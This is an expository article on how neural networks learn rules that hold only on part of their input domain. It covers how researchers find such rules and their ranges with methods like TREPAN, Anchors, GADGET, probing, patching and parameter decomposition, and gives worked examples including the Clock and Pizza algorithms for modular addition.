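# Identifying and revising local regularities learned by neural networks

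## What is a local regularity in a neural network?

A local regularity in a neural network is a rule or formula that correctly describes what the network does on some inputs but fails on others. For example, a network that labels words by part of speech may tag "play" as a noun whenever it comes right after "a" or "the", but rely on different cues in other sentences. Networks learn such rules from training examples rather than from programmers, so researchers have to find them by experiment, much as they would in a natural system. Finding a rule is often easier than telling where it stops holding, or what will happen to it when the network is trained again on other data.

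### Networks and their training

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a neural network as a mathematical function composed of many small functions, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The sum usually includes a constant, the bias, which can be counted as another weight. The architecture, meaning the number of neurons and how they connect, stays the same during training, so whatever a network has learned is in its weights.

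The weights start at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, the training data. A learning algorithm called gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and different dataset.

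*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats the training data as samples from an underlying distribution, or source. New inputs from the same source are in-distribution. Inputs from a different source, such as numbers larger than any in the training data, are out-of-distribution. Researchers normally check a trained network on a test set of examples they kept out of training. These usually come from the same source too, so a high score on them is weak evidence about how the network handles out-of-distribution inputs.

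Simon and colleagues point out that one can record every weight and every intermediate value in this process. The process is still hard to understand because it has so many parts and because of how they interact. A regularity is valuable because it is much shorter than the list of weights.

### What "local" means

A regularity is a rule or formula that describes how a network's outputs or internal states depend on its inputs. Its regime is the set of inputs or conditions in which it holds. A regularity is global if its regime covers the whole domain of the task, and local otherwise.

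Much of the work on explaining neural networks uses "local" in a different sense, where a local explanation accounts for a single output, such as why the network labeled a particular photograph "beagle". *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) places methods on a range from explanations of individual samples, through "semi-local" explanations of a group of similar inputs, to explanations of the whole network. Most local regularities fall somewhere in the middle of that range.

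"Local" can also refer to a place inside the network, as when researchers trace a behaviour to one layer or to a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out that behaviour. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call such a part a "component" and define it as a subset of the weights. Location is separate from regime, since a rule that holds for very few inputs may involve neurons throughout the network, and a small group of weights may do the same job on every input.

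Two neurons are enough to show a local regularity at work. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1),

where ReLU, a very common choice for the fixed function in a neuron, returns its argument if that is positive and zero if it is not. For inputs between 0 and 1 the second term is zero and f(x) = x. Above 1 both terms count, and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The output therefore climbs to 1, turns, and falls: it is 0.5 at x = 1.5, zero at x = 2 and −1 at x = 3. Now suppose that all the training inputs lay between 0 and 1. "The output grows with the input" is true of every training example, and of every test example from the same range, and it is false for everything above 1.

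The −2 cannot have come from the data. The second neuron outputs zero between 0 and 1, so replacing the −2 with any other number would leave the outputs there, and the loss, unchanged. Plain gradient descent therefore does not change that neuron's weights from their random starting values, and the network's behavior above 1 depends on those values. With a 0 in place of the −2, the output would have kept growing without bound.

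### Coverage and precision

Researchers can draw the regime on paper for two neurons, but for a real network they have to estimate it from samples, mainly using two measures, coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule applies. Precision is the share of those inputs on which the network behaves as the rule predicts. Suppose a researcher tries a rule on 1,000 inputs, 800 of them meet its condition, and the network's output matches the prediction on 760 of those. Coverage is 800/1,000 = 0.80 and precision is 760/800 = 0.95. The rule is wrong on the other 40 inputs that meet its condition and makes no prediction for the remaining 200.

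Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, gave these two quantities a formal definition. Let D be a distribution of inputs z, and let A(z) be 1 if z meets the conditions of rule A and 0 if it does not. Then

cov(A) = E[A(z)], with z from D,

prec(A) = E[1{f(z) = f(x)}], with z from D restricted to inputs that meet A,

where x is the input whose output they wanted to explain, and the bracketed indicator is 1 when the network gives z the same output as x. An "anchor" is a rule whose precision reaches a set level, 0.95 in their experiments, and among anchors they preferred the one with the largest coverage.

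Ribeiro and colleagues wanted coverage because local explanations, in the single-output sense, do not show which other inputs they apply to. They call this the problem of unclear coverage. For example, one such explanation might be that the word "not" pushed a film review towards "positive", which is correct for "This movie is not bad". A reader who applies this to "not good" will be wrong. The anchor for the same review is "if both 'not' and 'bad' occur, the output is positive", so a reader can see that it does not cover "not good".

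Precision compares the rule with the network's output, not with the correct answer, so a rule that predicts a network's mistakes can have perfect precision. Coverage and precision also both depend on D. For the two-neuron network, the rule "if x is above 0.5, the output is above 0.5" has coverage 0.5 and precision 1 when inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the same rule on the same network has coverage 0.75 and precision two thirds.

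### Why the training data do not settle the rule

The arbitrary −2 is an example of what philosophers call underdetermination. A finite body of evidence is compatible with more than one rule, and the rules disagree about cases outside it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example in this field, in which a network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and has to accept or reject it. For a string of length n, o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols.

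The equal-count rule accepts the string if o(n) = c(n), meaning it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nested rule also requires that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that each closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening bracket and none is left unpaired.

| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Kind present in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | yes |
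| (() | reject | reject | yes |
| ))(( | accept | reject | no |

Li and colleagues built a training set of a million strings, half of which satisfy both rules and half neither, so strings such as "))((", which satisfy only the equal-count rule, never occur. A network can get a perfect score with either rule, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them. In their experiments, some networks learned one rule and some learned the other. If the designer intended the nested rule, equal-count is a shortcut, a simple rule that works in the training data only because of a correlation that fails outside them.

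The missing strings are common. Of the 1,048,576 bracket strings of length 20, 184,756 have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and only 16,796 of those are properly nested, so the two rules disagree on about 16% of all strings. Li and colleagues had to leave these strings out on purpose. The problem is worse with ordinary data than in the puzzle, because nobody knows which kinds of example are missing.

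Many different candidates can pass the same finite test. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) studies finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol and move between a fixed number of states. For the very easy task of recognising strings that contain an A or a 0, it uses 38,019 different automata that all give the right answers on one finite set of test strings. Some of this variety is harmless, since two machines can differ internally and still agree on every possible string. Wang and Murfet note that many different settings of a neural network's weights can likewise yield the same function. The variety in the bracket puzzle is harmful because the functions themselves differ.

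Underdetermination also arises when a researcher describes a trained network. Several descriptions may fit every input she has tried, just as several rules may fit every training example. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore says that researchers should always ask which alternative explanations remain compatible with the evidence. For the bracket networks, testing "))((" would separate the two rules, but a researcher would need to have thought of the rival rule to know to try it.

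### The domain of invariance

Philosophers of science studied rules of limited range long before anyone looked for them in neural networks. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argued that most useful generalisations in biology or economics are neither exceptionless laws of nature nor mere accidents, the only two possibilities the traditional view allowed. He proposed asking which changes each generalisation would still hold under, and he called that set of changes its domain of invariance.

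Woodward's main illustration comes from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Somebody who tests a car on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the top speed. A driver can use this relation to control the car's speed, but it fails on a hill, in a head wind, or after a mechanic has cleaned the spark plugs. The engineering principles behind the car still hold under all of these changes. The relation therefore has some invariance, though much less than the principles, and for Woodward it can still explain the car's speed under the conditions where it holds.

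He distinguishes changes in the variables in the generalisation from changes in background conditions, and this distinction is useful for networks. The input corresponds to the pedal, the weights to the engine, and fine-tuning to the mechanic's work on the engine. A regularity may hold for every input tested and still disappear after a little more training, so an account of how far it holds needs to cover changes to both the inputs and the weights. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) makes the general point that robustness and invariance always refer to a certain set of changes.

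Another of Woodward's examples shows why precision alone is not enough. Treated as a rule, "All men who take birth control pills regularly fail to get pregnant" has a precision of 1, yet the pills are irrelevant because the outcome would be the same without them. Woodward's test is to intervene by changing the thing named in the condition, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Similarly, if a network rates nearly every review "positive", the rule "if the review contains a comma, the output is positive" will have high precision, and we would have to delete the comma to find out that it is irrelevant.

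Woodward's clearest cases of one regularity being more general than another are those in which its domain wholly contains the other's. The ideal gas law fails when the attraction between molecules and their own volume become important. Van der Waals' equation holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some of those circumstances too. In the two-neuron network, f(x) = x holds for x from 0 to 1, while f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| holds for all x ≥ 0. Often neither domain contains the other, so the two regularities can't be ranked this way. They can always be ranked by coverage, but somebody has to choose the distribution.

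According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), a mechanism for recalling facts should work the same way for geography, politics and literature, and researchers should look for what stays constant across these subjects. That is a reasonable aim, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given network has one such mechanism or several.

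### Are networks mostly made of local rules?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, states the opposite expectation in close to its strongest form. A heuristic usually means a simple rule that gives the right answer on some inputs without following the full correct procedure. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* uses the word for any local, simple and interpretable function that a network has learned from its training data, such as taking the logical "and" of two features or looking up a fact. On this view, each layer contains many heuristics, later layers work on their outputs, and a network handles new inputs when it can combine heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The hypothesis allows for search and planning, provided that these are also built from heuristics.

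*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found evidence that the network learned many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. It could not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

The main doubt, which the essay itself raises, is that one can decompose anything into heuristics given enough of them. A table with one entry for every input is a bag of rules with perfect precision, and it would "explain" a network that follows the nested rule just as well as one that memorised a million strings. The essay replies that people must also be able to understand the decomposition, a claim that could at least turn out false. It also acknowledges that researchers find simple rules more easily than complicated structures, so the evidence will favour heuristics whatever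 networks are really like.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate among linguists, argues that today's language models do not rely purely on shallow heuristics, although earlier models often relied on heuristics that could mislead them. This contradicts the hypothesis less than it seems to, because many small rules, combined well, can produce behaviour that is not shallow. The disagreement becomes more concrete when researchers write the rules down, count them, and measure their coverage and precision on inputs that were not used to find them. A few rules that hold widely would give very different results from a million rules that each fit one example.

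## How can a rule and its range be read from a network's inputs and outputs?

The simplest way to look for a network's rules is to study its inputs and outputs without looking at its weights. A researcher chooses inputs, records the network's output for each, and looks for a rule that fits the results, together with the region where it fits. She can get as many examples as she likes, including ones that no dataset contains, by running the network on new inputs.

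### Decision trees grown from a network's outputs

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that turns a trained network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a chart of questions about the input, in which each answer leads to another question or to a final class. Each path through the tree gives a rule and its range. The answers along the path define a region of inputs, and the class at the end is the network's predicted output there.

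TREPAN first relabels each training example with the network's class, so that its decision tree copies the network, including its mistakes. It then picks the question that best separates the classes, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats this within each part. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of examples as the parts shrink, but TREPAN generates more by drawing a random value for each feature, within the limits set by the earlier answers, and running the network on the result. Craven and Shavlik had it use at least 1,000 examples for every question.

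To choose which part of the tree to extend next, TREPAN gives each end point n the score

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the coverage of the path that ends at n and fidelity is its precision. An end point with a reach of 0.30 and a fidelity of 0.80 scores 0.06, while one with a reach of 0.05 and a fidelity of 0.50 scores 0.025. TREPAN extends the first, even though the tree does worse at the second.

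On four real datasets, TREPAN trees of at most 15 questions agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. For heart disease, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, the TREPAN tree in 81.8%, and a tree that a standard program grew directly from the data in 71.0%. The network had evidently learned something that a small tree could express but that the standard program did not find. The agreement figures are averages, so a tree that agrees with its network on 94% of examples may still have one path that usually disagrees with it.

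### Anchors, step by step

A tree has to make a prediction for every input. The Anchors method, the source of the definitions of coverage and precision above, instead starts from a single input and looks for the widest reliable rule around it.

Suppose a network approves or rejects loans, and we want a rule for one approved applicant, a 40-year-old homeowner with a high income and no debts. Half of all applicants have a high income, 60% have no debts, 40% own a home and 97% are 21 or over, and these traits are independent. Unknown to us, the network approves everyone aged 21 or over who has a high income and no debts, and rejects everyone else.

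| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.291 | 1.000 |
| high income | 0.582 | 0.500 |
| no debts | 0.485 | 0.600 |
| owns a home | 0.291 | 0.400 |
| 21 or over | 0.300 | 0.970 |
| high income, no debts | 0.970 | 0.300 |
| high income, owns a home | 0.582 | 0.200 |
| high income, 21 or over | 0.600 | 0.485 |
| high income, no debts, 21 or over | 1.000 | 0.291 |

In its basic form, the search begins with the empty rule and tries adding each condition that is true of our applicant. For each candidate rule, it samples applicants who meet the condition and counts how many the network approves. "High income" has the highest precision, 0.582, so the search keeps it and tries adding a second condition. "High income, no debts" has a precision of 0.97, which is above the threshold of 0.95, so the search stops. Adding the age condition would raise the precision to 1, but Anchors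 selects the wider rule once the threshold is met.

The search estimates precision from samples, so it doesn't have the exact values in the table. If the network approves 97 of 100 sampled applicants, the true precision could easily be below 0.95, whereas 1,940 approvals out of 2,000 make that very unlikely. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore continue sampling until they are confident that a rule passes or fails, and they concentrate the samples on the leading candidate and its closest rival. Their full version keeps ten candidate rules at each step, since the best single condition may not be part of the best pair, and returns the passing rule with the widest coverage. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code for text returns the shortest rule instead, because computing coverage takes a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts. Length is only a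 rough substitute for coverage, since "21 or over" and "owns a home" both have one condition, but one covers more than twice as many applicants as the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on a network with two layers of 50 neurons, using data on incomes, reoffending and loans. Average precision on new cases was 95.6%, 93.4% and 96.7%, close to the target, but the rules applied on average to only 7.6%, 1.1% and 16.6% of cases. Several rules chosen to overlap as little as possible can together cover many more cases. For another kind of model on the reoffending data, ten such rules covered about half the cases.

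Rules are narrowest near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input flips the output. The method needed nine conditions, including race, age band and occupation, in its rule for one man whom the model gave a 57% chance of a high salary. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) lists the same drawback in astronomy.

A stated range helps people predict a model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 26 students explanations of a model and asked them to predict its output on new cases or answer "I don't know". After one anchor for the income data, students made a prediction in 43% of cases and were always right. After one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that gives each feature a weight, they made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. The anchor mainly helped students recognize when not to predict. After a second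 explanation, the anchor group's precision was 87.4% and the LIME group's was 89.9%, so the anchors no longer had an advantage in precision on this dataset.

### Splitting the input space by effect

Anchors works best when the output is a class. When the output is a number, researchers more often want to know how it changes as one feature changes. They usually take a real example, vary that feature while holding the others fixed, and plot the output as a curve. Averaging these curves over all examples gives a partial dependence plot.

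The average can be badly misleading. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, trained a small network on 500 noisy examples of

y = 3x₁ + x₃ if x₃ > 0, and y = −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise,

with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The network learned this well, accounting for 94% of the variance in new examples. Yet the average curve for x₁ was almost flat, as if x₁ had no influence, because half the curves rose steeply and half fell equally steeply.

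Their method, GADGET, looks for a way to divide the inputs so that the curves within each part have the same shape. It first shifts each curve vertically so that its mean is zero. For a region A it then computes

R(A) = Σₖ Σᵢ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄(xₖ))²,

where hᵢ(xₖ) is the height of example i's curve at the k-th value of the feature, and h̄ is the average curve in A. It tries every feature and every threshold, keeps the split with the smallest total R over the two parts, and repeats the process within each part.

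At x₁ = 0.5, ignoring noise, half the curves are at 1.5 and half at −1.5. Their average is 0, and the mean squared distance from it is 2.25. Splitting on the irrelevant feature x₂ leaves both kinds of curve in each part, so the mean squared distance stays at 2.25. Splitting on x₃ at 0.5 separates out some of the rising curves and reduces it to 1.5, while splitting on x₃ at 0 reduces it to zero. In the experiment, GADGET split x₃ at −0.003, which removed about 98% of the spread in the curves for x₁.

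GADGET extends *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022), which finds a separate set of regions for each feature. GADGET can find one set for several features. Applied to a model that predicts survival from the Titanic's passenger list, REPID split the effect of age by sex, class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell sharply between birth and about age 20 to 30, while for women who had paid a high fare it stayed high at every age. The splits removed 64% of the spread in age's effect, so the effect still varied within these groups.

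More splits would have removed more of the spread. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues prove that GADGET eventually reduces the spread to zero if it can split on every feature that matters. A lookup table would also reach zero, so this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The user has to decide when to stop, for instance by requiring each new split to reduce the spread by at least a set fraction of the previous split's reduction.

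Three papers use regions in other ways. Explanation methods often give different answers about which features matter. *GRANITE* (2026) chooses regions that reduce these differences and computes each explanation with reference data from inside the region. *Regional Explanations* (2026) groups inputs by how much removing each feature raises the error, and names the choice of regions as a key remaining challenge. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses regions found in a reference model to build a new model whose feature effects add up within each region.

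The rule can also be an equation. In *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*, Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran trained networks on many inputs and fitted the outputs with a short sum of terms from a prepared library. Symbolic regression, a related technique, searches more freely for a formula. The fitted formula is global if the inputs cover the whole range and local if they cover only part of it. They also hoped that the formula would predict the physics better than the network does outside the training range. Where it does, it no longer matches the network's outputs, which is one way a simplified stand-in can fail to describe a network when the inputs shift.

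### Which queries, and how realistic?

Coverage and precision depend on the distribution of inputs, so a change in the sampling can change which rule a search returns. If a bank for students uses the same loan network, and 20% of its applicants are under 21 instead of 3%, the precision of "high income, no debts" drops from 0.97 to 0.80. This is below the threshold, so Anchors now returns the three-condition rule, with a coverage of 0.24. The result also depends on the list of possible conditions. The Alan Turing Institute notes that Anchors needs to cut continuous features into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. A list with "over 25" in place of "21 or over" would have put the edge of the rule in the wrong place.

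Text has no obvious distribution to sample from. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words in a sentence with similar words of the same grammatical type. The procedure analysed in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) instead replaces words with the placeholder "UNK". A network may well react differently to the two kinds of replacement, and then the same sentence gets two different rules. The best response is for a researcher to state which distribution she used and measure the rule again on the inputs she cares about.

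A more serious problem is that many queries resemble no real input. TREPAN samples each feature separately, so it can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. On tabular data, Anchors takes all the features outside the rule from one real row, which preserves their relations to each other but not to the features in the rule. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues show the effect by repeating their simulation with x₁ almost equal to x₃. The network still accounted for 92% of the variance in new examples. But drawing the curve for an example with a high x₃ requires lowering x₁ to −1, a combination that was absent from training. The network's outputs for such combinations may depend as much on its random starting weights as on the data, as with the two-neuron network's outputs for inputs above 1.

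One remedy is to change each example's feature value only slightly. Accumulated local effects, a method that GADGET can use in place of partial dependence, divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. An example with x₁ = 0.52 might contribute only the difference between the outputs at 0.5 and 0.6. The method averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages. With this version, GADGET found the correct feature and roughly the correct threshold despite the correlation, but this version provides no information about what the network does far from the data.

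*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* argues that the unrealistic queries are acceptable because they serve only to find regions, and even biased curves will spread out where the effect of one feature depends on another. This addresses the worry about missed regions, but noise or correlated features can also spread the curves and produce false regions. To deal with false regions, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues shuffle the correct answers, retrain the model several times, and check how much spread appears when there is nothing to learn. The check is sensible, but it requires retraining, so it can't be done with only the finished network's outputs.

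Unrealistic inputs can show which features a rule does not require. To explain why an image network labelled a photograph "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and pasted other pictures over the rest. The network was still over 90% confident of "beagle" when the dog seemed to be underwater or to have a human body. These pictures show that the network does not need legs or dry land to recognise a beagle.

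### Same outputs, different networks

Perfect agreement with a network's outputs does not show how the network computes them. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN would work equally well on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores examples and looks up the most similar one. If such a classifier gave the same outputs as a network, TREPAN could not distinguish the two.

The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) makes this concrete. Add two more neurons whose contributions cancel:

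g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 3) − 5·ReLU(x − 3).

The functions f and g are equal for every x, so no query can distinguish the networks. If we train both a little further on inputs above 3 with new target values, the extra neurons in g receive updates, stop cancelling, and change the output there in a way that f, which lacks them, does not match. A rule inferred from queries can therefore describe a network's current behavior exactly and still not help us predict how further training will change it.

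Many uses of these rules don't require knowing how the network works inside. According to one anchor, a model of reoffending predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues could conclude that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair without knowing its inner workings. The methods are now most useful for this kind of auditing, especially on tables with a dozen or so named columns. With hundreds of features, regional methods would produce hundreds of plots, and Anchors needs a great deal of sampling, which *MAnchors* (2025) reduces by reusing rules from earlier inputs. A precise rule with a clear range is also a good starting point for researchers who want to study the network's internals, because they can use it to decide which computation to look for and on which inputs.

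## How can a regularity be found inside the network?

No query can distinguish the two-neuron network f from the four-neuron network g, but anyone who inspects them can count the neurons. Finding a regularity inside a larger network takes more work, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Or they can start from a concept, such as verb tense, and look for parts that correspond to it.

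Both approaches study activations, the numbers that neurons output while the network processes an input. A layer's activations can be written as a vector h with one entry per neuron. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that is useful for trying out the tools. It takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The neuron h₁ equals x but has no connection to the output, while h₂ is connected to the output but is always zero.

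### Probes, ablation and patching

A linear probe is a formula, v·h + b, that predicts a property of the input from the activations h. A researcher fits v and b on examples for which she knows the property, then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples. Both the direction v and the accuracy depend on the dataset she used. In the tiny network, a probe that looks only at h₁ recovers x perfectly, although h₁ has no effect on the output. So an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

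Ablation tests whether the network uses an activation. The researcher sets the activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and records how the output changes. Setting h₁ to zero does not change the output, while setting h₃ to zero makes the output zero for every x.

Patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input. For example, researchers can run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the activation of one part, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris", that part matters for recalling locations. In the tiny network, inserting h₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Each patch uses one pair of inputs, so researchers average over many pairs to get a result for a dataset.

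Both methods can miss important parts. Makelov and colleagues note that some language models have backup parts that become active when a researcher disables the main part, which makes the main part look unimportant.

### Circuits, sparse features and attribution graphs

Researchers can piece together a circuit by patching one part after another. In a well-known example, they found a circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". GPT-2 is a transformer, a kind of network that turns each word into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running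 total at each position, called the residual stream.

Kevin Wang and colleagues found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name to the end. This circuit describes one behaviour on one dataset of sentences built from templates, and a different dataset may give a different circuit.

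Heads and neurons are often poor units for such a description, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse dictionary learning looks for better ones. It approximates each activation vector as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where the directions dᵢ, called features, are the same for every input, and only a few of the amounts fᵢ differ from zero on any one input. There are usually more features than neurons. The researcher gets a list of features and the inputs on which each is active, but she still has to work out what those inputs have in common. The features also depend on the dataset from which she collected the activations. Sharkey and colleagues consider the theoretical foundations of such methods weak.

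An attribution graph shows how features combine on a single prompt, such as one asking a language model to add two numbers. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, and the number on each arrow measures how much one feature contributed to the next. Researchers usually build the graph on a simplified copy of the network so that these contributions add up, which means they need to check the graph by changing features in the original. A graph for one prompt doesn't show whether the model handles other prompts the same way.

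### Splitting the weights

Features describe activations, which change with every input, whereas what the network has learned is in its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore divide the weights themselves into parts,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

Parameter decomposition aims to split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses smaller parts and trains a second set of functions to predict which ones each input needs. It then removes random amounts of the parts predicted to be unnecessary and checks that the output stays the same.

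The decomposition covers all the weights under study and gives a candidate regime for each part, which is the set of inputs for which the network needs that part. For the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), a sensible decomposition has one part for each neuron. The network needs only the first neuron's part for inputs between 0 and 1, and both parts for inputs above 1. A researcher can therefore find the boundary at 1 without looking for it, but only by trying inputs on both sides. Both papers worked mainly with small networks whose correct decomposition was known in advance, so they are weak evidence about how well the approach works on large ones.

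### Adding on a clock face

In one case, researchers have derived a network's regularity almost completely. The task is addition modulo p, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Hours on a clock work like this with p = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on this task with p = 113. They used 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs for training. The network fitted these pairs quickly but took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right.

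They found that the network uses a procedure later named the Clock algorithm. It works with one or more frequencies w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number. For each frequency, the embedding places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), which is at angle wa on a circle, and does the same for b. The attention heads and MLP then add the two angles with the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

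sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input, so the last layer can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. When a + b passes p, the angle wraps around the circle, so the network needs no separate step to take the remainder.

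Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with w = 2π/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, the point (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 is at 205.7°, the point (−0.901, −0.434). The identities give a cosine of 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. That point is at 102.9°, which is where the number 2 sits, and 9 does leave a remainder of 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
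|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2π/7 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| w = 4π/7 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| w = 6π/7 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but two wrong answers come fairly close at 0.62. Those two wrong answers are different for each frequency, so adding the scores across frequencies leaves the right answer far ahead. With p = 113, the closest wrong answers at a single frequency score 0.998, so the extra frequencies matter much more.

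Nanda and colleagues found this structure by applying a Fourier transform, which measures how strong each frequency is in a pattern. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sum of the five score formulas accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

They then tested the formula by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the MLP's activations, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. Removing these raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Scores computed from the formula alone gave a lower loss than the network's own, so the 5% of variance that the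 formula misses evidently makes the network slightly worse overall.

This is unusually strong evidence for a global regularity because the researchers could check every possible input, which is impossible for almost any other task. They also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network that performed only one task.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock must multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention makes this easy, because one input can determine how strongly a head copies the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with p = 59 and its attention fixed to weight the inputs equally. The network still learned to add, and its embeddings still formed circles, but it calculated the answer differently.

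It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. By the standard formulas for sums of sines and cosines, the midpoint is

m = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

Midpoints of pairs with the same answer all lie on one line through the centre. With p = 7, the pairs 5 + 4, 6 + 3, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 all give 2. The first two have midpoints at 231.4° and the last two at 51.4°, directly opposite. The network therefore has to compute which line the midpoint is closest to, or equivalently, which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it.

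*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) shows these slices. To make one, a researcher takes a grid of points in the plane of the circle, feeds each point into the rest of the network, and colours it by the network's output.

To get from the line to an answer, the network has to double the angle, and absolute values are enough for this. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Applied to the two coordinates of m, this gives

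|m₁| − |m₂| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b)).

The same trick on axes turned by 45° gives the sine. Neurons can easily compute absolute values, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The last step is the same as in the Clock, so the score for answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

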